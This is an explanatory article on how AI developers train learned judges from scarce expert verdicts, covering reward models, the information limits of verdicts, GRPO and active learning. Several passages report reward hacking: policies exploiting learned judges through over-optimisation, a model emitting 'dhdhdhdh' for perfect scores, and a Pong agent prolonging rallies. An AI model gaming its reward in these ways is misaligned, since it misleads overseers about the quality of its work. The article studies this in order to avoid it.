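# Learning expert judgement from few verdicts: sample efficiency, cost and whether models learn the reasons

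## Expert verdicts, learned judges and the question of cost

Companies train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by trial and reward. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can often be a program. In medicine, law or research planning, it usually takes an expert to tell good work from bad. Experts are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with one another. Researchers are studying how far a model can take over this grading after training on a small number of expert verdicts.

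No program can rank two research plans, because a plan's worth shows only when somebody has carried it out, and sometimes not even then. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of judgement in AI safety research, starts from a set of questions. One example is what research would help when a team's tests show strong defences against prompt injection (commands that an attacker hides in the text a model reads), yet new attacks get through once the system is in use. A language model wrote three plans for each question, and experienced researchers judged them.

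A programmer can test a function that sorts dates with unit tests, short programs that run the function on known inputs and compare the results with the right ones. Grading the ten-thousandth attempt this way costs no more than grading the first. When a computer works out a score without a person, from a unit test or a match with a known answer, the score is an *automatic reward*. Developers call training on such rewards *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). According to *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the scoring function returns a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The scoring function need not contain the answer, since there are many correct ways to write a function and good tests accept them all.

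When only a person can grade the work, the basic data are *expert verdicts*. An expert verdict is one qualified person's judgement of a piece of work, given as a choice between two items, a score or a pass/fail mark. A choice produces a *preference pair*, which is two outputs for the same task with a label for the one the judge prefers. Experts can also give *written feedback*, which explains what is good or bad in an output, or grade with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that are often weighted. The researchers who graded plans for Baig and colleagues used nearly all of these at once. They scored each plan from 1 to 5, ranked the three plans for each question, reported their confidence and added notes. Their rubric tied the bottom of the scale to typical language-model output and the top to the work of a full-time safety researcher. A verdict's *rationale* is the set of considerations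 that determine it. Experts can put some of their rationale into words, but perhaps not all of it.

Most of the established methods use choices, largely because people find them easier. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people compared two clips of a simulated robot far more consistently than they scored one. But choices can leave out what matters most. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) drew on 26,804 blind choices and more than 376,000 rubric ratings by over 700 clinicians, who judged medical answers from 13 language models. It concluded that the clinicians' choices are a poor guide to how safe they rate an answer. A model can therefore learn different things from the same person's choices and ratings.

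### From verdicts to a trained model

The standard procedure is to collect expert verdicts, fit a model that predicts them, and use that model's scores to train a second model to do the task better. The model that stands in for the expert is the *learned judge*, and the model it grades is the *policy*. Developers can also make a learned judge by prompting a model to predict the verdicts instead of training it. Some learned judges write an assessment before giving a mark. One that outputs only a number is a *scalar reward model*.

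Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for language models with InstructGPT, an early relative of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, on which the team trained the initial policy. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 preference pairs, but these overlap heavily and so provide much less evidence than 36 independent verdicts. When the team shuffled the pairs together as though they were independent, the reward model overfitted: it learned accidents of the data and predicted new verdicts worse. In a separate experiment, the team split the contractors into five groups and trained five reward models, each on the rankings of four groups. The models predicted the choices of contractors in their training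 groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time.

The formula for fitting such a judge goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assigns every output a hidden score r and turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If the judge scores plan A at 2 and plan B at 1, the probability that the expert prefers A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because a score is meaningful only relative to another score. Fitting adjusts the judge to make the experts' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the expert's choice, which here is 0.31 if she chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. In this example, the unexpected verdict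 pushes the two scores nearly three times as hard as the expected one. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for error by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even on easy pairs.

The formula assumes that experts judge every output on a single scale from worse to better. But an expert might prefer plan A to plan B for its safety, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its cost. Each verdict is reasonable, yet no set of scores can reproduce all three. Even when the verdicts do fit on a single scale, the scores don't show which consideration decided each comparison.

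In the last step the policy produces outputs, the judge scores them, and training shifts the policy towards outputs that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 further prompts for this step, without any human labels. They also subtracted from the judge's score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that without such a limit the policy may exploit the judge's errors instead of improving. *Over-optimisation* is the point in training after which the learned judge's score keeps rising while the expert's score falls. Many developers drop the penalty when they train on automatic rewards, which are harder to exploit in this way.

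A learned judge is useful even when the expert is better, because training can require more graded outputs than a human expert has time to score. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained small models to write short stories and plans for alignment research with an expert's score on every output, and needed up to about 100,000 graded outputs to reach the best result. They could do this only because their expert was itself a model, a larger version of Claude. The researchers who worked for Baig and colleagues took 90 minutes to grade 15 plans, or six minutes each, and at that pace 100,000 plans would take one person 10,000 hours. Christiano and colleagues had faced the same problem with simulated robots and Atari games, and used a learned judge to solve it. People compared clips covering less than 1% of what the policy did,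 and the judge graded the rest. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which nobody had a program to score, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

Non-experts made each of those comparisons in three to five seconds. Labels were therefore cheap enough that Christiano and colleagues saw little value in saving more of them, since computing already cost about as much. That reasoning does not apply when each verdict takes a specialist minutes.

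### What it would mean to capture a judgement

The question is whether a model can learn an expert's judgement from few enough verdicts that the learning costs less than continuing to pay the expert. The relevant measure is *sample efficiency*, the performance reached for a given number of expert verdicts. The cost must include the verdicts used to fit the model, the further verdicts used to check whether it still agrees with the expert, and the computing. The comparison is fair only if the model's grading does the same job as the expert's, which depends on what counts as capturing the expert's judgement.

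A model captures expert judgement in the weakest sense if it predicts the experts' verdicts. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the preferences of working scientists. On pairs it had not trained on, the biology version picked the scientist's choice 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability, while the best general-purpose reward models were near chance. The paper concludes that scientific taste can be "statistically captured". It also reports that the models beat the human *agreement rate*, which is how often a second expert independently gives the same verdict. This is possible because a model fitted to many scientists can average out the individual quirks that affect a second scientist's verdict.

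A stronger claim is that the judge can train a policy whose work the expert rates higher. Accurate prediction on a fixed set of pairs does not show this, because training changes the outputs that the judge has to grade. Ye and Benton measure success by the *performance gap recovered*, which is the improvement from a cheaper method as a share of the improvement from training on the expert directly. For the short stories, direct training raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100. A small model given the expert's grading instructions but none of its verdicts produced scores that correlated with the expert's, but training against it recovered only 8% of the gap, about three points, before over-optimisation set in. For the research plans, the gap was 18 points, and training against a more capable small model recovered 39% of it. Correlation with the expert's scores was therefore only loosely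 related to usefulness for training. The expert in both cases was a larger Claude model, so it remains unknown how a human expert would have scored the results.

The most demanding sense is that the model bases its verdict on the same reasons as the expert and would change the verdict if those reasons changed.

Prediction can succeed while the other two fail. Suppose an expert likes research plans whose first experiment could prove the idea wrong. In the plans she has graded, the careful authors who design such experiments also tend to list many baselines, the existing methods against which to compare a new one. A judge that only counts baselines might then match her choice in 80 pairs out of 100, which is better than many human colleagues would do. If a policy is trained against this judge, its plans may improve a little at first, since a few baselines are useful. Soon it writes plans with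 fifteen baselines and an experiment that could not prove the idea wrong, and the judge's scores rise while the expert's fall. The judge never measured whether an experiment could prove anything wrong, and its makers could not have learned this from the 80% agreement.

Something close to this happened to Christiano and colleagues on the video game Pong. They fitted a judge only to comparisons collected at the start of training, using a program with access to the true score in place of a human. The resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the rallies went on for ever. The judge had learned a part of the goal that was enough to rank early play. Baig and colleagues provide more direct, though informal, evidence on whether models learn the reasons behind verdicts. When they showed models examples of researchers' past preferences, the models' written justifications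 often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to favour. Such a shortcut can predict the verdict on the next plan, but it is of little use if that plan is built on a technique that nobody in the examples has judged.

### Scarcity and difficulty

Human judgement can fall short as a training signal because nobody can judge the work, or because the people who can judge it cannot judge enough of it. Discussions of *scalable oversight*, the general problem of supervising capable AI systems, have often focused on the first problem. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem*, argues that the second is more central.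 On this view, a person with enough time could understand any one of a system's actions, but the system takes far too many actions for anyone to spend that long on each. For example, a reviewer can check every line of a code change that an AI agent proposes, but cannot do this for thousands of changes a day. The aim is then to get better oversight from a given amount of human time.

Learning from few verdicts helps when good expert verdicts are scarce, but not when no expert can give one. Shlegeris distinguishes actions that are expensive to check from actions that are impossible to check. He grants that an action that would take a project's whole budget to check might as well be impossible to check. But he thinks the distinction matters a good deal for the first very powerful systems, whose actions humans could mostly understand with unlimited money.

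In practice the two are harder to separate than this suggests, as research plans show. Before any discussion, the researchers in the *TASTE* study agreed with colleagues outside their own discussion pair on 53% of pairs of plans, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A model that learned those verdicts perfectly would have learned mostly noise, or one person's taste. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers had discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the verdicts held with strong confidence. The final benchmark, which also requires a gap of at least two points between the two plans' scores, reaches an estimated 77%, and the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matches its labels 60% of the time. Some of the initial disagreement came from researchers misreading a plan in haste, and some was about substance, such as whether a technique would work. It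 seems right to treat scarce verdicts as the problem for the pairs of plans on which experts converge once they have had time, and to be wary of any claim to have captured expert judgement on the rest.

That extra care uses more of the experts' scarce time. The discussion took another hour for every five questions, on top of the 90 minutes of solitary grading, and the filters then discarded most of the possible pairs. Whether a developer should buy many quick verdicts or a few slow ones depends on how much a model can learn from each. Shlegeris suspects that the case for slow verdicts will grow stronger. He argues that if larger models learn more from each example, the best way to train them may be with far fewer and far more expensive labels than developers use now.

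## What one verdict can teach, compared with an automatic reward

Information theory limits how much a model can learn from one verdict, whatever the training method. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. An expert who picks one of two research plans therefore gives the model at most one bit, and less if the model could already guess her choice.

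Mistakes lower the ceiling further. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that the expert gives it with probability a. Binary entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome of probability a is:

H(a) = −a log₂(a) − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

H(a) equals 1 when a, the probability that the expert is right, is one half, and falls to 0 as a approaches 0 or 1. After the verdict, the model cannot know whether the expert was wrong, and that uncertainty amounts to H(a) bits. The verdict therefore carries at most 1 − H(a) bits. For an expert who is right three times in four, H(a) is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81, so a verdict carries at most 0.19 bits.

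A toy example shows how many verdicts these ceilings imply. Suppose an expert judges research plans by one of a million possible standards, all equally plausible at the start. Halving a million candidates about 20 times leaves one, so a model needs about 20 bits to identify her standard.

| How often the expert is right | Bits per verdict, at most | Verdicts needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20 |
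| 95% | 0.71 | 28 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 2,800 |

One verdict from an expert who is right 95% of the time gives about as much information as a hundred verdicts from experts who are right 55% of the time. When accuracy is close to 50%, halving an expert's margin above 50% quadruples the number of verdicts needed for the same information.

This matters when choosing between many quick verdicts and a few slow ones. If two researchers err independently and equally often, the 53% agreement that Baig and colleagues measured before discussion implies that each was right about 62% of the time, and the 68% agreement afterwards implies 80%. The most one verdict can teach then rises more than sixfold, from 0.04 bits to 0.28, while discussion added only two-thirds to the grading time. Part of the rise came from discarding the less confident verdicts, so the gain per hour of expert time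 was smaller than these figures suggest.

The numbers in the table are minimums. A model can reach them only if every comparison splits the remaining candidates into equally likely halves, and most comparisons don't. Almost any standard prefers a coherent plan to an incoherent one, so a verdict on that pair provides almost no information. The expert's mistakes must also be independent. If she always overrates plans that use a technique she invented, asking her again only repeats the error. Finally, the model must combine the verdicts perfectly, and ordinary training falls well short of that.

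Richer forms of verdict can carry more information, though rankings add less than one might expect. Three plans can be ranked in six orders, so a ranking of three carries at most 2.6 bits. Nine outputs can be ranked in 362,880 orders, so one of Ouyang and colleagues' rankings of nine carries at most 18.5 bits. That ranking covers 36 pairs, but because the pairs overlap, it can carry only about half as much information as 36 separate verdicts. Written feedback has no such low limit, since an expert can write as much as she likes.

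### What a pass/fail check carries

The same arithmetic applies to automatic rewards, but here the limit comes mostly from predictability, because a good unit test is rarely wrong. If the policy passes the test with probability p, each check provides at most H(p) bits on average, which is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. At a 1% pass rate, 99 out of 100 checks confirm a predictable failure, so the average check provides less than half as much information as a comparison by an expert who is right three times in four.

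A common way to train on these rewards is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), in which the policy makes several attempts at the same problem and the checker scores each one 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score to get that attempt's *advantage*, and many versions also divide by the spread of scores in the group. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or fragment of a word) in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative advantage, within a limit on how much one step may change any token's probability.

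Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the policy, although the developer has paid to generate it. At a pass rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no success. Some developers keep sampling until a success turns up, which can triple the computing cost on average, according to *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026).

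An automatic reward, then, carries no more information per label than an expert verdict. Its advantages are that each further check costs almost nothing and that the same attempt always gets the same score. A developer can run a million checks at 0.08 bits each, and can raise that figure by choosing problems of the right difficulty. The developer can also use one reference answer to grade every attempt at its problem, whereas an expert's choice between two plans does not directly grade a third. But a faulty test repeats the same error on every run, so running more checks does not average it out.

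### How little each attempt teaches

Several writers have argued that reinforcement learning on language models wastes a lot of information. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". In his example, a model attempts a maths problem a hundred times and reaches the right answer in three. Training raises the probability of everything in those three attempts, including the wrong turns the model took before recovering. A person who had solved the problem would review the work and separate the good steps from the bad.

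Grading every step of a solution is the obvious remedy, but Karpathy argues that nobody knows how to do so automatically without a learned judge, which a policy can exploit. He recalled a training run in which the scores suddenly became perfect. The policy's solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was absent from the judge's training data and happened to get full marks. He thinks such a judge may work for ten or twenty training steps, but not for hundreds.

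In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and each token provides up to 16 bits early on and about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning on a pass/fail task, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one bit, and perhaps a million on long tasks with many actions. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information for the same amount of computing.

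His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the information per attempt, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. He also grants that some bits are worth little, such as those that encode the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. His best guess is that reinforcement learning produces depth in the tasks it covers at the expense of breadth elsewhere.

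*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers tools for training models, tested a consequence of the same reasoning, that if reinforcement learning conveys little information, a small change to the model should be enough to hold it. LoRA freezes the model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. Even the smallest version of LoRA, with a rank of 1 and 3 million added weights, matched training the whole model. In supervised training, where a model imitates text token by token, low-rank versions fell behind once the dataset became too large for them.

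The result agrees with the prediction but doesn't measure how much information the model absorbed, which must have been less than 320,000 bits. The 32 checks on each problem compare attempts with the same reference answer, so they cannot provide more information than that answer contains. If each answer is a whole number below 1,000, it contains fewer than 10 bits, and 10,000 answers contain fewer than 100,000 bits.

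Yet the method works. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels speculative, reports that models often improve markedly within ten training steps. It also reports that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than using the single pass/fail score, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. The author suggests that most of the bits in text are irrelevant to the task, such as those that determine which of two synonyms comes next, while the one bit at the end of an attempt concerns only success. A few relevant bits are enough when the model is already close to the desired behaviour, but they are far too few to teach it a language from scratch. The author therefore agrees with Patel that pretraining must first bring the model to a reasonable pass rate.

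That seems to be the right reading of Ord's figures, and it matters even more for expert verdicts. Ord measures information per unit of computing. When an expert grades the work, her time is usually the scarcer input, and each bit she supplies takes the same minutes of reading whether the policy used a thousand tokens on the plan or a million. The number of bits she must supply limits the learning, and that number depends on what the model had already learned before she began.

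### Eliciting a judgement and teaching one

In the toy problem, a million standards were equally plausible at the start. A pretrained model has been trained on a great deal of criticism, advice and argument about what makes work good, so it favours some standards over others. If pretraining has narrowed the million to eight equally plausible standards, the verdicts need to supply only 3 bits. For an expert who is right 75% of the time, the minimum number of verdicts falls from 106 to 16. In this case the verdicts are *eliciting* a judgement, because they pick out a standard the model learned in pretraining.

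*Teaching* a judgement means conveying a standard that the model does not have. Suppose the standard would fill a 300-token page if the expert wrote it down. Ord estimates 3 bits per token for a well-trained model, so the page would hold about 900 bits. An expert who is right 75% of the time would need to make at least 4,800 choices to convey it. Better algorithms can approach that minimum but cannot go below it. Only elicitation can work with very few choices, because the model has already learned most of the standard in pretraining.

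*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) applies a bound of this sort to AI safety. A designer who conveys a goal to an agent through choices must provide at least as many bits of choice data as the agent's version of the goal contains about the designer's true one. The paper argues that safe behaviour would require an impractically large number of bits. How strongly this argument applies to an expert's standard depends on how much of the standard has to come from her.

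A one-bit verdict can also settle many questions that the expert wasn't asked. In *Leveraged Learning*, Chernowitz (2026) defines *leverage* as the uncertainty that answers remove divided by the information they carry. His simplest example has two yes/no questions. A learner with no expectations must hear both answers, and each bit received removes one bit of uncertainty, so the leverage is 1. A learner who knows that the two answers differ can deduce one from the other, so the leverage is 2. If the learner thinks there is a 10% chance that the answers are the same, the leverage is about 1.5.

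In this example, both learners have a 50% chance of guessing the first answer correctly. The better-informed learner's only advantage is its information about how the answers are linked. A model might likewise predict an expert's verdicts no better than chance before training and still learn her standard from a handful of them, if its predictions already reflect which verdicts go together. Low initial accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a judgement will take many verdicts to learn.

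Chernowitz assumes that the learner's expectations are correct. A learner who is certain that the answers differ, when they are the same, will hear the first and get the second wrong with complete confidence. A judge that expects good plans to list many baselines can go wrong in the same way, and the same expectation that let it learn from few verdicts will spread the error to every plan it grades.

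The usual design of a scalar reward model relies on elicitation. Liu, Shi and Sun describe how developers remove the final layer of a pretrained language model and attach a component that converts the model's internal representation of an output into a score. In the simplest version, training on the verdicts sets one weight for each feature of that representation, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 features. If none of them represents whether an experiment could prove an idea wrong, no choice of weights will make the score depend on it. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, which lets the features change, but then many more weights have to be set from the same verdicts.

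### Learning from a handful of examples

The most striking evidence that a few examples can draw out ability a model already has comes from mathematics, where a program grades every attempt. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba specialised for mathematics, on repeated attempts at a single problem. The model improved by 17.8% on average across the test benchmarks. Training on four problems worked as well as training on about 1,200.

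The reference answer to one maths problem holds only a few bits, which is too little to teach a model that much mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. The benchmark scores alone would not show this.

Still, the phrase "one example" makes the method sound more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the work of choosing the problem. Sixteen problems that the researchers had selected worked better than 16 random ones, so some of the benefit came from the selection. The method also worked less well on other models. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, the gains were smaller and training was unstable. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, training on one problem produced a gain of 6.9%, four problems produced 9.4%, and the full training set produced a larger gain than either.

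*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examined why models differ so much. The researchers ran RLVR on several families of models with 8, 32, 64, 512 and 2,048 examples, drawn at random within strata rather than selected for quality. Success with few examples depended on whether a model's pretraining had covered the subject well. To check this, the researchers gave Llama further pretraining on mathematical text, after which its behaviour in reinforcement learning resembled Qwen's. Because they changed the pretraining directly, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between families, which differ in many ways.

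The choice of problems matters as well as their number. For *Learning from Less*, a 2026 study of small open models, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues wrote programs that generate problems about counting, graphs and spatial reasoning, and that control the problems' size, variety and difficulty. Training on a mixture of difficulties needed as little as a fifth of the examples that training on easy problems did, probably because a mixture contains more problems near the model's limit, where the outcome of a check is hardest to predict. Models trained on simpler problems also improved on more complex ones. A program can generate an unlimited supply of such problems with their answers, but no program can do this for research plans.

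If every attempt at a problem fails, the policy learns nothing from GRPO, but it can still learn from a demonstration, a worked solution to imitate that contains thousands of informative tokens. Yan and colleagues' method, FEST, trains Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with only 128 demonstrations, picked at random from a dataset of about 46,000 problems. On these 128 problems, FEST makes the demonstration more likely and the policy's own attempts less likely. The weight on this objective shrinks during training so that the policy does not simply memorise the demonstrations. On the remaining problems, the policy trains with ordinary GRPO.

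The average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.8 with reinforcement learning alone to 42.4. Two other random sets of 128 gave 41.3 and 41.2, so the gain is real but modest, at 1.4 to 2.6 points. Every part of the method contributed. When the team kept the demonstrations and the shrinking weight but stopped pushing down the policy's own attempts, the score was 39.9, no better than with reinforcement learning alone.

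The number 128 also counts only the demonstrations. FEST still used reference answers for the other 46,000 or so problems, and without them there would have been no GRPO to improve on. The reasoning in the demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, a language model, rather than from human experts. The experiment shows that a few worked solutions can add something to a large supply of automatic rewards, at least for a small model in mathematics. It remains unknown how much 128 solutions by a human specialist would add in a field without a large supply of automatic rewards.

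### Who supplies the reference answers

A developer who uses automatic rewards may still have to pay experts, but to write answers rather than grade attempts. A program can compare a policy's answer with the right one only if somebody has established the right one. Textbooks and online forums have plenty of answers for school mathematics, but few for questions at the edge of a field. Yan and colleagues mention Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge whose 2,500 questions took the work of 1,000 people with graduate degrees.

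A policy can also be trained on its own answers. It attempts each problem several times, and the most common answer serves as the label. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that mathematics scores rose at first under this method and then collapsed. When most attempts agreed on a wrong answer, training made that answer more common, so the labels in the next round were even worse. Removing the wrong labels prevented the collapse, which shows that they caused it.

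Wang and colleagues asked which problems are worth an expert's answer. Their measure is the distance between the advantages GRPO would compute from the true answer and those it would compute from the majority answer. If five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer, two are right and one is wrong in some other way, training on the majority answer would move the policy towards the wrong answer and away from the right one. The distance in this case is 5.3. If the other three attempts were also wrong, the advantages from the true answer would all be zero, and the distance would be 2.8. An expert's answer is worth most when the policy sometimes finds the solution but its majority answer is usually wrong.

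The measure requires the true answer, which the developer hasn't bought yet. So the team trained two small classifiers on information from the attempts, such as their lengths and how the answers cluster. The first picks out problems on which the majority is probably right, and the policy trains on those without the developer buying any answers. The second predicts which of the other problems' true answers would change the training most. The developer buys those answers and drops the problems that neither classifier selected.

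With true answers for 20% of the problems, the method brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to an average of 43.6 on six benchmarks. The untrained model scored 25.4, and training raised this to 36.5 with no true answers and 44.6 with all of them. The method thus achieved 95% of the gain from full labelling with a fifth of the labels, and 91% and 85% with two smaller models. When the 20% were chosen at random and the other problems used majority answers, the score was 35.5, slightly lower than with no true answers, so the true labels did not make up for the false ones that remained.

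No experts took part in this study. The dataset already contained the answers, and the team hid each one until the method requested it. A real specialist would need time to solve each problem and would sometimes get it wrong. But each answer she wrote would let the team grade every later attempt at that problem without consulting her again.

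## Choosing which answers to show the expert

Wang and colleagues needed fewer reference answers because they requested only those that would change the training most. A developer can spend less on expert verdicts in a similar way. The policy can generate any number of answers to a question, but the expert has time to compare only a few, and some comparisons improve the learned judge far more than others. In *active learning*, the current model is used to choose which data people label next. For preferences, this usually means showing the expert the pairs whose verdicts the learned judge is least able to predict.

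A verdict can be hard to predict because the judge hasn't yet learned the expert's standard, or because the two answers are about equally good and she would choose almost at random. Asking her helps only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, developers train an *ensemble*, a set of judges that learn from the same verdicts but start from different random weights, and look for pairs of answers on which the judges disagree.

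Suppose half the judges give plan A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the verdict. But each judge on its own leaves only H(0.9) = 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is what the verdict should teach about which judges are right. If every judge says 50%, the average is again 50%, but the difference is zero. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose pairs by this rule:

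information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each judge's prediction)

A simpler measure is the variance of the judges' predictions, which is 0.16 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

Christiano and colleagues, who made the 900 comparisons behind the simulated robot's backflip themselves, were already choosing pairs by variance in 2017. They trained three judges, each on a different random resample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they meant to show, and showed those on which the judges' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. The benefit of collecting comparisons throughout training was clearer, as the endless Pong rallies had shown.

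Later work found other ways to reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught the same simulated robot a double backflip from 300 human comparisons by using a judge that takes earlier moments into account. The robot failed to learn the double backflip from a judge that scores each moment separately, because such a judge cannot count rotations.

Researchers have since applied active learning to language models, where the judge starts from a pretrained model but the policy has to handle every kind of request instead of learning a single task. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported that choosing pairs of answers based on the judge's uncertainty achieved high performance with far fewer queries. However, they trained only the judge and never updated the policy.

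### How DeepMind's method works

A Google DeepMind team that includes several of the same researchers has since trained both. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) started with a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, that had already learned to follow instructions by imitating examples. The learned judge, a scalar reward model, started from the same network. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, summarising, mathematics, science and other topics, and the method processed them in batches of 64.

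For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers. It draws every token at random from the five most likely ones, so the answers differ. The answers form 120 possible pairs, and the rater sees one pair.

The method needs an ensemble to choose that pair, but training a hundred 9-billion-parameter judges would cost far too much. The team instead attached 100 small add-ons to one large network, increasing its size by less than 5% in total. Each add-on contains one network with fixed random weights and another that trains on the verdicts. Together they adjust the main score, so every answer gets 100 slightly different scores. Training brings these scores closer together on answers like those the rater has already judged, while the random networks keep them apart on unfamiliar answers.

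The method then computes 100 predictions of the verdict for each of the 120 pairs and sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark about the water in lettuce and cucumbers is positive or negative. The pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a verdict would show little more than which wording the rater prefers. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

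After 64 verdicts, the method updates the judge and then the policy, and the updated policy writes the answers for the next batch. The judge learns from the verdicts through the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy learns from the judge's predictions. For an answer Y paired with another answer Y′, the update changes the probability of Y in proportion to this signal:

signal = P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

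P is the judge's prediction and ε is a small positive constant. A penalty also keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent versions. The method applies the signal to both answers in the pair that the rater saw, and to the answers that the judge scored highest and lowest among the 16. The policy then answers another 64 prompts and trains on the judge's scores alone. In total, 64 verdicts lead to 512 training signals for the policy.

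Asghari and colleagues call ε an *affirmative nudge*. Suppose the judge gives Y an 80% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the signal is +0.3 for Y and −0.3 for Y′. An ε of 0.05, for example, changes these to +0.35 and −0.25. Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. The team says earlier online methods also do this. Stopping before the collapse or training more slowly avoided it, but both produced a weaker policy than the nudge did.

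The team shows that the nudge works but doesn't explain why. Plausibly, making an answer less likely makes others more likely, and these may include nonsense that no rater has judged. When training raises the probability of some answers more strongly than it lowers that of others, more of the probability stays on answers the policy already writes.

### The gain from learning online and the gain from choosing pairs

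The team tested each policy on 1,000 new prompts and measured its *win rate*, the average probability that the rater would prefer its answer to the original policy's. In offline training, the original policy writes all the answers, and the judge and policy train only after the rater has finished. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the full method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

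The full method differs from offline training in both when it makes updates and how it chooses pairs. The team ran two further versions, which help to separate the effects of these differences.

| Method | Policy that writes the answers | Pair that the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original policy throughout | Random |
| Periodic | A policy retrained from scratch every 25,600 choices | Random |
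| Online | A policy updated every 64 choices | Random |
| Full method | A policy updated every 64 choices | The pair with the largest variance |

Asghari and colleagues report a large gain from learning online, measured by comparing the online version with the offline one, and another large gain from choosing pairs, measured by comparing the full method with the online version. The tenfold figure compares the full method with offline training, so it includes both gains and does not measure the benefit of choosing pairs alone. The full method also has a larger scoring component, but giving that component to the other versions did not improve them.

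Learning online helps because the expert judges answers from the current policy. An offline judge is trained only on verdicts about the original policy's answers. As the policy improves, the judge must rank kinds of answers that the expert has never compared, and what it learned about telling poor answers apart becomes less useful.

However, training has to wait for the expert. The researchers who worked for Baig and colleagues took 12 minutes to compare two research plans. At that pace, a batch of 64 pairs takes nearly 13 hours of expert work before the next update, and 20,000 pairs would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. That is a tenth of the 40,000 hours needed for 200,000 pairs, but few developers could pay for it. A policy that has to learn one expert's standard in one field may need far fewer verdicts than a general assistant does, though the experiment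 did not test this.

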